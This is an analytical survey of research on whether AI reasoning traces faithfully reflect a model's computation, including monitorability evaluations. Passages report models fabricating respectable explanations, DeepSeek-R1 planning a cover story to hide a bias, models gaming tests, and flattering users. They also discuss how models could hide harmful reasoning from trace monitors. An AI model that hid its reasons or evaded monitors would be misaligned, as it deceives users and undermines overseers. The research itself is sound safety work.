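### How a trace can smuggle in the answer

The restriction doesn't stop the model from working out the answer while it reads the question and then writing that answer in the trace. A trace such as "Raspberries ripen in June, so the total is 187" would earn nearly the full reward. The model could also copy the question into the trace, which would give the second stage everything the researchers had removed.

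Viteri and colleagues give several reasons to think this is rare in practice. One is the limit on the length of the trace. In a test on Wikipedia articles, the model had to predict the next 100 tokens from a trace of 50, so it couldn't write them out in advance. But the answer to a school maths problem takes only a few tokens, so for those problems they argue instead that the model can't work out the answer in the forward passes it spends reading. This is plausible for an eight-billion-parameter model adding fifteen numbers, but much less so for the strongest current models, which AISI found could solve hard competition problems without written working.

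The model could also hide the answer in a private code, but there is better evidence against this. The penalty discourages unusual text, and the traces helped other models predict the answers. Even GPT-2 benefited, and a small model from 2019 could hardly have deciphered a sophisticated code. But GPT-2 could have copied an answer stated plainly in the trace, as the weaker readers often did in Cheng and colleagues' experiments.

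When Viteri and colleagues damaged the traces by deleting or altering characters and words, the model that saw only the trace lost an average of 8.9 percentage points more accuracy than the model that also saw the question. This shows the answer depends on the trace, but the design would produce that result anyway, because only one model can fall back on the question. Damaging a trace that merely states 187 would have a similar effect. Viteri and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the trace is sufficient for the answer, not that it mirrors the model's internal computation.

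### An older lesson from highlighted words

Researchers had found the same weakness in earlier systems with two stages. In a *select-then-predict* model, one network (the selector) highlights part of a text, and another (the predictor) classifies the text from the highlighted words alone. If m_s is the selector, m_p the predictor and x the text, the output is

m(x) = m_p(words of x that m_s(x) highlights).

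Many researchers considered the highlights faithful by construction, since the predictor had no other input. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, showed why this isn't enough. In their invented example, a review calls a film about the history of Iran interesting but expresses disappointment that it is so short. If the selector has learned to associate "Iran" with negative reviews, and to highlight words that people would give as reasons, it could classify the review as negative because of "Iran" and pass only "disappointed" to the predictor. The predictor does use "disappointed", but replacing "Iran" with "Hawaii" in the review would reverse the result.

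The bottleneck therefore lets us be sure what the predictor used, but not why the selector chose it. The postcode in the loan example works like "Iran" in the film review. It determines what goes into the program but doesn't appear in it.

Jacovi and Goldberg also describe "Trojan" explanations, in which the highlights carry information in a form that readers wouldn't expect. The selector might highlight the beginning of a text for one class and the end for another, and the predictor could then ignore the highlighted words and use only their position. To test whether real systems could do this, they trained a separate classifier on only the positions of the highlights. On film reviews, where guessing gives 50%, it scored between 54% and 69%, depending on the original system's training method. This shows that the information was available to the predictors, but not that they used it. On the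 same reviews, the select-then-predict systems made 13% to 22% more errors than models that read the full text.

They proposed reversing the order. A model first classifies the full text, a selector then looks for words that support the result, and the model has to reach the same result from those words alone. The highlights are now presented as evidence for a decision the model has already made, rather than as its cause. Because the model made that decision from the full text, the highlights can't reduce its accuracy.

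### Keeping only traces that lead back to the label

*CRAFT* (Gajjar and Shah, 2026) uses a similar check to train small models for mobile networks, which give their reasoning before they classify traffic into one of four types. The researchers first gave a larger model, Gemma 4 31B, the measurements and the correct label, and had it write a trace justifying that label. The same model then had to name the label from only the measurements and the trace. The researchers kept the trace only if the model named the correct label, then trained the small models on those traces.

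Gajjar and Shah call these traces causally informative, but their filter is too weak to establish that. Gemma has the measurements in the second step, so it may not need the trace. Subtracting its success rate on the measurements alone, as tests of counterfactual simulatability do, would help with this. The trace may also include the label itself, since Gemma had the label when it wrote the trace. Deleting statements of the answer, as Pal and colleagues did, would help here.

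The traces did not reduce accuracy. Qwen 3.5 2B classified 81% of the traffic correctly with a trace, and 77% when trained to give only the label. CRAFT leads by much more in the paper's main comparisons, but many of the competing models failed because they never produced a label in a usable format. On a second task, detecting radio interference, a model trained with CRAFT was right in 94.9% of cases (56 of about 59). These scores measure correct labels and valid formatting, so they don't show whether the small models use their traces.

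Cahlik, Alves and Kordik (2025), in *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models*, generate both the answer and an explanation for the user from the same trace. They trained language models to imitate simple classifiers such as logistic regression. The model first writes a compressed trace of its intermediate results, such as "1,0,0,0,1" for a mortgage application. It then generates the answer and the explanation separately, with neither in the context for the other.

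Agreement between a model's answers and explanations is meaningful only when the model makes mistakes, because a correct answer and a correct explanation always agree. The most useful case is therefore Llama 3 8B, which got 89% of the answers and 87.5% of the explanations right when imitating logistic regression. If the mistakes had been independent, the answers and explanations would have agreed about 79% of the time, but they agreed 96.5% of the time. This is good evidence that the model used the same intermediate results for both. However, the model can still see the question. The trace is also less readable than the others, because a reader can't follow "1,0,0,0,1" without the explanation.

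### Answering parts of a question separately

An earlier design, *factored decomposition*, controls which steps can influence one another. Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) tested it in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*. A model breaks a question into smaller ones and answers each in a fresh context, without seeing the original question. For instance, to find out whether two bands had the same number of members, it could ask about each band separately. The model then receives the original question again, with all the smaller questions and their answers, and gives a final answer.

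The researchers tested a model related to Claude 1.3 on 1,200 multiple-choice questions. The bias column shows how much accuracy changed when they added something misleading to the prompt, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user.

| Method | Accuracy | Answers that changed after mistakes in the trace | Effect of bias on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary trace | 86.0% | 9.6% | −11.3 points |
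| Smaller questions, same context | 85.6% | 28.7% | −16.0 points |
| Smaller questions, separate contexts | 81.8% | 33.6% | −3.6 points |

Breaking up the question was enough to make the model rely more on its written steps, but the model became less susceptible to bias only when it answered the parts in separate contexts. Using separate contexts lowered accuracy by about four points, which removed most of the benefit of reasoning, since the model scored 79.7% without any.

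Separate contexts help with decomposability, because a reader knows exactly what text the model had when it answered each smaller question. They don't show how the model chose those questions, and a biased model could ask only about facts that favour one side. The final step also includes the original question, so the model can still ignore the smaller answers.

### Making the weights readable

All these designs leave at least one stage to a network that nobody can read. A much more ambitious option is to make the network itself readable. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes small models trained on Python code with most of their weights forced to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had only a few connections. To find the part of a network that performs a given task, the researchers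 removed as many units as they could while keeping performance on that task. The part that remained in the sparse models was about one-sixteenth the size of the part that remained in ordinary models of similar ability.

For example, a model has to close a string of text in Python with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The researchers found that an early layer produces two signals at the opening mark. One shows that a quotation mark is present, and the other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later layer uses the first signal to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. This takes 12 units and 9 connections, few enough for a person to follow by hand.

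The explanations also helped the researchers predict behaviour on new inputs. One model decides how many brackets should close a list by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the whole text. The researchers predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model leave out a bracket. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Reasoning traces rarely help people predict errors that nobody has seen yet.

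The method is still far from practical for a model that writes useful traces. Gao and colleagues spent about a day on each of three tasks they had chosen because they looked simple. Sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues consider training frontier models this way infeasible.

Even in these small models, most weights have no known explanation. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set individual weights to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short rule for when each weight matters. For example, in a model trained on children's stories, one weight matters around words such as "called" and "shouted".

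They then tested the rules on new text. A rule counted as an explanation if restoring the weight only where the rule applied undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring it everywhere else undid at most 25%. The rule also had to apply to no more than half of the text. About 15% of the nonzero weights they sampled from a model by Gao and colleagues reliably passed, compared with 0.4% in Pythia-70m, a small ordinary model. This is a large improvement, but decomposability requires an explanation for every parameter. The rules are also only partial explanations, because they describe when a weight matters but not what it contributes to the calculation.

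## Is a readable trace a model, a stored state or an explanation?

Lipton's criteria apply to models, and it isn't obvious that a reasoning trace is one. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* treats traces as a part of the computation that the network needs on hard problems. Levy and colleagues, in *State over Tokens*, describe them as a stored state. Barez and colleagues judge them as explanations and find that they often fail. The choice matters because a stored state only has to let the computation continue from it, so a trace can succeed as one and still fail as an explanation by giving readers the wrong reason for the answer.

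### What a model has to do

The loan rule is a model because it determines the output, covers a range of inputs and needs nothing else to run. Four facts about an applicant give the score, the rule works for any applicant, and the clerk needs only the table and some arithmetic.

A trace often nearly determines the output. Once the triangle trace has reached "5 + 12 + 13 =", the network will almost certainly continue with 30. There are exceptions, such as the model that stopped its tally at 93 and answered 198.

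But the trace covers only one triangle. A reader could apply its method to a triangle with legs of 8 cm and 15 cm and get the right perimeter, 40 cm, but nothing in the trace guarantees that the network would use the same method or give the same answer. Lipton makes a similar point about saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influence an image classifier. Changing a single pixel may produce a very different map, whereas the weights of a linear model hold for every input.

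A trace also can't run by itself. It has no effect until a network or a person reads it, and either reader adds knowledge that isn't in the trace. The programs from two-stage designs come closer to being models. Ordinary software can run the raspberry program, and it works for another bush if the numbers are changed. For any other kind of question, though, the network has to write a new program.

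### Text that the network needs

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* points out that reinforcement learning usually shapes a trace much as it shapes the network's internal activations, only through its contribution to the answer. The comparison also shows a trace's limits, since the text, like the activations in one layer, doesn't represent the whole process behind a prediction.

The paper says a model might reason in writing out of necessity, because it can't do the task otherwise, or out of propensity, a habit it could drop and still do the task. For the necessary kind, the paper proposes an "externalized reasoning property", which holds that on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the trace as working memory, and people can understand the trace by default.

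The claim about working memory follows from the limited depth of a forward pass. The claim about understanding has weaker support because it depends on a habit that models learn in pretraining and that later training could change. Even if both claims are true, only some of the reasoning has to appear in the text, so a model could write out the harmless part and do the incriminating part internally.

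*Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) tests how much a model's actions depend on its trace. An agent manages four files, each locked or unlocked, and has to archive every unlocked log file without touching a locked one. The first message gives each file's initial lock state. Occasionally, a background job switches the lock on a random file and announces which file it switched, but not whether it is now locked. The agent can always work this out, because the full history of events stays in its input.

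With reasoning, the share of Qwen3-8B's attempted file moves and deletions that involved a locked file fell from 22.8% to about 2%. For Qwen3.5-9B, it fell from 15.2% to between 3.4% and 4.8%.

To find out whether the content of the trace mattered, the researchers took 400 saved situations for each model and changed only the text before the next command. The table shows the share of attempts that hit a locked file. (These rates aren't comparable with the ones above, because the researchers selected the situations and always took the model's most probable tokens.)

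| Text before the command | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3.5-9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 40% |
| As many dots as the model's own trace has tokens | 47% | 40% |
| A trace from a different episode | 82% | 40% |
| A correct table of all locks and locations | 32% | 16% |
| The model's own trace | 6% | 4% |

The dots gave each network extra forward passes but hardly helped. *Opening the Black Box* (2026), a survey of research on multi-step reasoning, suggests that the meaning of the steps may matter less than the computing time they add. The result with the dots is evidence against this suggestion, though it may still hold for other tasks, such as the number puzzles that small transformers solved with a row of dots.

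In another experiment, Mouseli and Moayedi wrote pairs of histories that differed only in whether one file was locked. When they gave Qwen3-8B the locked version with the trace it had written for the unlocked version, it moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs. It never did so with the trace it had written for the locked version. Switching the history while keeping the same trace changed whether the model moved the file in at most two pairs. In the first section's probability formula, this means p(answer | input, trace) barely depended on the input.

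This is strong evidence that a trace can be part of the computation, though it comes from one task and two small models by the same developer. When the file's lock had changed since the start, swapping traces still redirected Qwen3-8B but had little effect on Qwen3.5-9B.

*LLM Reasoning Is Latent, Not the Chain of Thought* (2026) argues instead that researchers should first study the path of hidden states inside the network, rather than the meaning of the written trace or the extra computation that any additional tokens provide. The swaps don't refute this, because text can affect an action only through the hidden states it produces. They do show that, in this task, a person can change what the network does next by rewriting the text.

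### Notes on a whiteboard

Levy and colleagues explain their view with an analogy. You are in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds your memory resets to what it was when you came in, and in each interval you can read the board and add one word. You would probably write down intermediate results. But you might do several calculations in your head and write only the last result, or use abbreviations nobody else would understand, so someone who looked at the board later could easily misread it.

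The person in the room stands for the network, each ten-second interval for a forward pass, and the words on the board for the tokens. Unlike the person in the room, ordinary people who use scratchpads also have a memory.

A stored state helps with the next steps of a calculation but may reveal little about the earlier ones. Suppose the clerk adds up the loan score row by row and stops after the late payment, leaving the number 54 on a piece of paper. A colleague can subtract 15 for the debt ratio and get 39 without seeing the earlier rows, but the 54 doesn't show that the applicant paid late.

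Levy and colleagues make the same point with the Catalan numbers, a sequence that comes up in counting problems. It starts with 1, and each later number follows from all the earlier ones:

C(n) = C(0) × C(n−1) + C(1) × C(n−2) + … + C(n−1) × C(0).

A simple function can extend a sequence by reading the numbers so far and writing the next one. To find the sixth number, one such function writes 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42, computing the last as 1×14 + 1×5 + 2×2 + 5×1 + 14×1. The function needed each earlier number, but few people would call "1, 1, 2, 5, 14" an explanation of the 42. The list also doesn't show which method the function used, because another formula gets 42 from 14 alone, as 14 × 18 ÷ 6.

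The function could also compute two numbers on each call and write down only the second. The list would then be 1, 5, 42, with half the results missing. (Levy and colleagues give the written values as 1, 2, 5, which seems to be a mistake.) They use the term "misconception of completeness" for the belief that the text shows the whole computation.

Their other example, about meaning, is a modified function that writes 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52. On each call it subtracts 10 from every number it reads, does the original calculation, and adds 10 to the result. At the end, it subtracts 10 from 52 and reports 42. It works just as well as the original, but anyone who takes the numbers at face value is wrong about every one. Levy and colleagues suggest that a sentence such as "I need to reconsider this approach" could likewise stand for something unrelated to reconsidering.

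The example proves that a useful state can have a hidden meaning, but not that language models use such codes. The swapped maze traces show that a small network can learn to use text that doesn't mean what it appears to mean. The paraphrasing tests suggest that large models don't rely on such codes, since a code like "add 10" would not survive rewording. Levy and colleagues say that pretraining on ordinary language may lead models to store their state in ways that match the words' ordinary meaning.

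Levy and colleagues are more categorical about explanation, and list it as a fact that the tokens are not a faithful explanation of the computation. The evidence supports the weaker claim that traces are often incomplete and sometimes misleading. A text can be both a state and an explanation, as the clerk's full working on the loan table is. Levy and colleagues' better argument is that these two uses place conflicting demands on the same tokens. The best notes for the network may be terse, redundant or out of order, while a reader wants a connected account. The network would also have to describe its reasoning in the same text it uses to reason.

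In Mouseli and Moayedi's *Computation, Not Memory*, "memory" means traces kept from earlier turns, so the title doesn't contradict the idea of a stored state. In eight-turn episodes, keeping these traces made almost no difference to Qwen3-8B if it also wrote a new trace each turn. In sixteen-turn episodes, keeping them in full reduced its error rate from 4.6% to 1.7%. Within a single turn, each new token still depends on the ones before it, as Levy and colleagues describe.

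Old notes can also do harm. In 75 cases, an earlier note correctly recorded that a file was unlocked, and then the background job locked it. Without fresh reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 31 of these cases when the note was still there and in 10 when the researchers had removed it.

Readers may also look for the state in the wrong sentence. Mouseli and Moayedi found that replacing the whole trace often redirected the model, but editing only the statements about whether a file was locked changed its move in just one pair. The move seems to follow the plan and conclusions in the trace more than the recorded facts. This fits the result for the correct table of locks, which also gave the model the facts without a plan.

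### Four conditions for an explanation

Barez and colleagues set four conditions that a trace must meet to count as a faithful explanation.

| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle trace could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Each step makes a difference to the answer | The answer stays 30 when someone replaces a step with its opposite |
| Causal dependence | The answer comes from the steps | The model copies 32 from a false hint |
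| Completeness | The trace includes every critical cause | The trace doesn't mention the hint |
| Soundness | The steps follow proper standards of reasoning | The trace gives the hypotenuse as 16 |

They also grade unfaithful traces by how misleading they are. A trace that rationalises an answer the model took from a hint is actively misleading. A trace containing an error that the model corrects without saying so is partly useful, since the answer is right even if the written steps aren't. If the model used a shortcut and described a longer method, they call the trace "lossy, not false". That seems too generous a description of their own example, the sum 36 + 59, where the model said it had carried the 1 but the analysis of its network found no such step.

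A step can be part of the computation and still explain it badly. In one example, a model gets a trigonometry problem with the hint "the answer is 4". It writes that a certain cosine is 0.8 and uses that value to arrive at 4. Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the computation and found that the model had worked backwards from the 4 in the hint to a cosine value that would produce it. The 0.8 is a working part of the state, but a reader would wrongly think that the cosine led to the answer.

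The condition of causal relevance is too strict when an answer has more than one sufficient cause. If the loan applicant had two late payments instead of one, the score would be 29. Removing either payment would raise it to 39, which is still a refusal, so neither payment counts as relevant under this condition. Yet a letter that left out both would be a poor explanation. Barez and colleagues know that networks have backup routes to the same answer. They describe a model that still gives 12 as the square root of 144 after someone deletes the step "144 = 12 × 12". They treat this as evidence against the trace, but the model may well have used the step when it was there.

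### Would a perfect explanation be the model itself?

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that any explanation of an opaque model must be wrong for some inputs. If an explanation matched everything the model computes, it would equal the model. People could then use it in place of the original, which would mean that the original had been interpretable all along. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the user can't tell when.

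An explanation can match every output and still be unfaithful. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model of its scores, found that this model depended on race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin replies that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which correlate with race in the data. Rudin would call models like ProPublica's "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

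The argument is about a separate model that someone builds afterwards to imitate the first. A trace doesn't imitate the network across many inputs, and it couldn't replace the network. The network also uses the trace as input while computing the answer, so the text can correctly describe a cause of the answer because the text itself is that cause. In Mouseli and Moayedi's task, the statement "the next command is to move this file" described what would happen partly because the statement caused it to happen.

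A version of the argument does apply to a single run, because no trace could record every operation that went into writing it. The small network from the school mathematics experiments performs about 250 million operations per token. If each token of the trace recorded one operation, writing that token would add another 250 million, so the number of unrecorded operations would grow with every token. Two-stage designs avoid this only in the stage that runs the program, where the written program is the model, as a perfect explanation would be by Rudin's argument.

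Rudin's point that an explanation can match a model's outputs for the wrong reasons also applies to traces. If a hint caused the answer but the trace justifies it by the facts of the question, the trace matches the output, like ProPublica's model, but gives the wrong cause.

Explanations may not need perfect fidelity, however. Barez and colleagues draw on the philosopher Will Fleisher, who argued in 2022 that idealised explanations of AI systems can give real understanding. Idealisation is common in science. Physicists, for example, explain why a heated gas pushes harder on its container by treating the molecules as tiny balls that don't attract one another. The attraction between real molecules hardly affects the result at ordinary pressures.

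This defence answers Rudin's demand for completeness, and Barez and colleagues accept it, asking only that a trace work as an idealised causal model of the computation. It covers the omission of details that make little difference to the model's answer, but not of a hint that changed the answer, since the hint is what a reader wanted to know about. Whether it covers the sum 36 + 59 depends on the question. "It added the numbers" is a fair idealisation for explaining where the 95 came from, but it doesn't help a reader predict which sums the network will get wrong.

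### Asking the model afterwards

A trace comes before the answer and can influence it, so it is more plausibly part of the mechanism than an account that a user requests afterwards, which can't have influenced the answer. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (Hao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) directly compares traces with such accounts.

They asked three models for lists of five, such as the greatest scientists of the 20th century. Each of the 50 questions had one item that nearly always appeared in the answer, in this case Einstein. They then inserted a first-person sentence into the model's trace with a reason to leave that item out. One version used a hateful reason, that Einstein was a human and the writer hated humans. The other used a plausible reason, that pseudoscientific groups had misused Einstein's name. They then asked the model why it hadn't mentioned Einstein.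 The last two columns of the table show how often it gave the inserted reason as its own.

| Model | Item listed, normal trace | Item listed, hateful reason | Item listed, plausible reason | Admitted hateful reason | Admitted plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.7% | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.8% | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.6% | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

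The inserted sentences usually changed the answers as intended, which is further evidence that traces influence answers. But the models' explanations rarely mentioned the hateful reason, and typically gave a fabricated, more respectable one, such as a wish to cover more fields of science.

The rates for the plausible reason may be too low. The paper first describes asking the question only if the item was missing, but later reports answers for all 30,000 runs with an inserted sentence. If the rates cover all these runs, DeepSeek-R1's 35.3% could rise to as much as 63% when counting only the runs in which the sentence worked. The same correction would raise its rate for the hateful reason only to about 7%.

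In the sample conversations in the paper's appendix, a system prompt tells the model that its reasoning is private and that users can't see it without permission. A model that withholds its reason may therefore be partly following instructions, though this doesn't justify making up a different one.

In one of these conversations, DeepSeek-R1 wrote a new trace before it answered the follow-up question. In that trace, it recalled the hateful reason, wrote that it "can't reveal that irrational bias", and planned a cover story that Einstein's main work was too early. It then gave the user this story. Someone misled by the answer would learn both the reason and the plan to hide it by reading the new trace. Reading the new trace would help much less in another conversation, where the model used it to recast the omission as a deliberate provocation to start a discussion.

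Hao and colleagues also examined Qwen3-8B's activations while it gave these accounts, and report that the activations aligned with a direction associated with flattery. The correlation of 0.56 is the highest for any item, so it is weak evidence about the typical case.

Software can make a model's later accounts of its reasoning even less reliable. Mouseli and Moayedi note that the standard chat format of the Qwen3 models deletes earlier reasoning between turns. Any later account is then based only on the question and the model's answer, so it is a guess at the model's reasons, as an outsider's would be.

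### The comparison with people

People also give false reasons for what they do. According to Barez and colleagues, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 that people often explain their choices plausibly but wrongly, without noticing what influenced them. In patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically disconnected, the half that controls speech made up reasons for actions that the other half had started.

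Lipton holds that people meet none of the three criteria and concludes that if they are interpretable at all, it is through the explanations they give afterward. The process by which people explain a decision may differ from the one by which they made it. This raises the question of why anyone should demand more from a language model's trace than from a colleague's explanation.

Barez and colleagues give three reasons. People in critical jobs face outside checks, such as documents and licences, but many users of traces check nothing else. Training can teach a model, deliberately or by accident, to keep its objectives out of its trace, and people don't normally receive such training. Researchers are allowed to inspect a model's activations, while law and morality forbid doing the equivalent to people.

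The argument about inspection is the strongest because it concerns a real difference between networks and brains, but its practical force is limited because the best tools give a satisfying picture of only some computations. The argument about outside checks concerns how people use traces, which they could change by running the code or looking up the medical guideline. The argument about training is less clear-cut than it sounds, because institutions can also teach people which reasons are acceptable to give. Lipton mentions admissions officers who credit "leadership" or "originality" for decisions that really reflect race or gender.

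The comparison shows only that people can rely on a decision-maker who isn't transparent, as patients rely on doctors. It doesn't show that the trace is transparent.

### Evidence instead of explanation

A doctor can use a fever as evidence of an infection without thinking that the fever explains it. Many safety researchers now make a similarly modest claim for traces, and *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* presents monitorability as a concrete alternative to faithfulness. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which announced the paper *Monitoring Monitorability*, defines it as a monitor's ability to predict properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another language model. OpenAI built 13 evaluations in 24 environments and sorted them into three types:

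- *Intervention tests* change something in the model's situation, for example by adding a hint. The monitor has to work out from the trace why the behaviour changed. The hint experiments described earlier inspired this type.
- *Process tests* use tasks with few possible solutions, such as a mathematics problem that requires one of certain theorems. Human experts list the possible routes, and the monitor has to detect which steps the model took.
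- *Outcome-property tests* concern something that researchers can measure in the result, such as whether a program games its tests. The monitor has to predict this from the trace or the actions.

OpenAI scores the results by multiplying the share of positive cases the monitor flags by the share of negative cases it doesn't flag. A monitor that flags 80% of positive cases and 5% of negative cases scores 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76, and one that flags every case scores zero.

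In almost every setting, monitors did much better with the trace than with only the actions and answers. Giving the monitor more time to reason also helped more when it could see the trace. Two large reinforcement learning runs didn't noticeably reduce monitorability, although OpenAI warns that much larger ones could. Scruples, which tests whether a model adjusts its moral judgements to please the user, was a clear exception, with very low monitorability. The newest OpenAI model in these tests was GPT-5 Thinking.

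OpenAI also tried follow-up questions, such as whether the model had meaningfully used a hint. These helped monitors, but less when monitors had only the new answer without the new trace. This agrees with the Einstein conversation, and OpenAI likewise concludes that models' answers don't readily reveal such information, but their traces happen to reveal more.

Suppose a model games its tests in 1 run out of 100, and a monitor that reads the traces catches 80% of those runs and wrongly flags 5% of the others. A flagged run then has a 14% chance of having gamed the tests, and an unflagged run about a 0.2% chance. The flag is a good reason to look closer, although most flagged runs didn't game the tests. The monitor can do this without a complete account of the computation, as long as the text differs often enough between the two kinds of run.

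Such figures hold only while models behave as they did in the tests. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that when a task doesn't require written reasoning, a harmless-looking trace is not strong evidence of safety, because the model could do the harmful part internally. It also criticises earlier tests of faithfulness for mixing up reasoning that models have to write with reasoning they only tend to write. A monitor that relies on such a tendency could fail if the tendency changes.

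### How much research depends on faithful traces?

Barez and colleagues surveyed 1,000 papers, taking the most recent ones, up to June 2025, that were at least eight pages long and mentioned chain of thought in their abstracts. GPT-4o read excerpts and sorted the papers into five levels. Papers at the first level made no claim about interpretability. Those at the second used the word only rhetorically, and those at the third (15.2%) showed traces to people as explanations without building on them. At the fourth level (18.6%), the method itself depended on the trace reflecting the computation, for example because the researchers diagnosed errors by reading traces. At the fifth (3.1%), a claim about safety or deployment depended on the trace reflecting the computation.

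The last two levels together make up the 217 papers mentioned in the first section, or 21.7%. The share was higher in medicine (14 of 35 papers) and autonomous systems (14 of 37), and about average in law and finance (3 of 13). It didn't fall over the period, even as evidence of unfaithful traces accumulated.

The overall figure is probably too high. One researcher classified a random sample of 100 papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels. In 10 of them, GPT-4o had found a claim that depended on faithful traces and the researcher had not, usually because the paper used traces in its method but never said they explained anything. GPT-4o would be expected to give about 22 papers in such a sample one of the two top labels, so nearly half of those labels may be wrong. The true share could be closer to 12%, plus any papers GPT-4o missed.

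Some of the papers at the safety level may not need a faithful trace either. The instructions to GPT-4o put monitoring for deception at that level, but Barez and colleagues later accept that monitoring can work with an unfaithful trace if the text contains some sign of the model's intentions. This defence is weaker for the medical papers. Barez and colleagues describe systems that analyse a chest scan, estimate the chance of lung cancer and write out how they reached the estimate. A doctor who relies on that text to learn what the system detected in the scan needs it to be an explanation.
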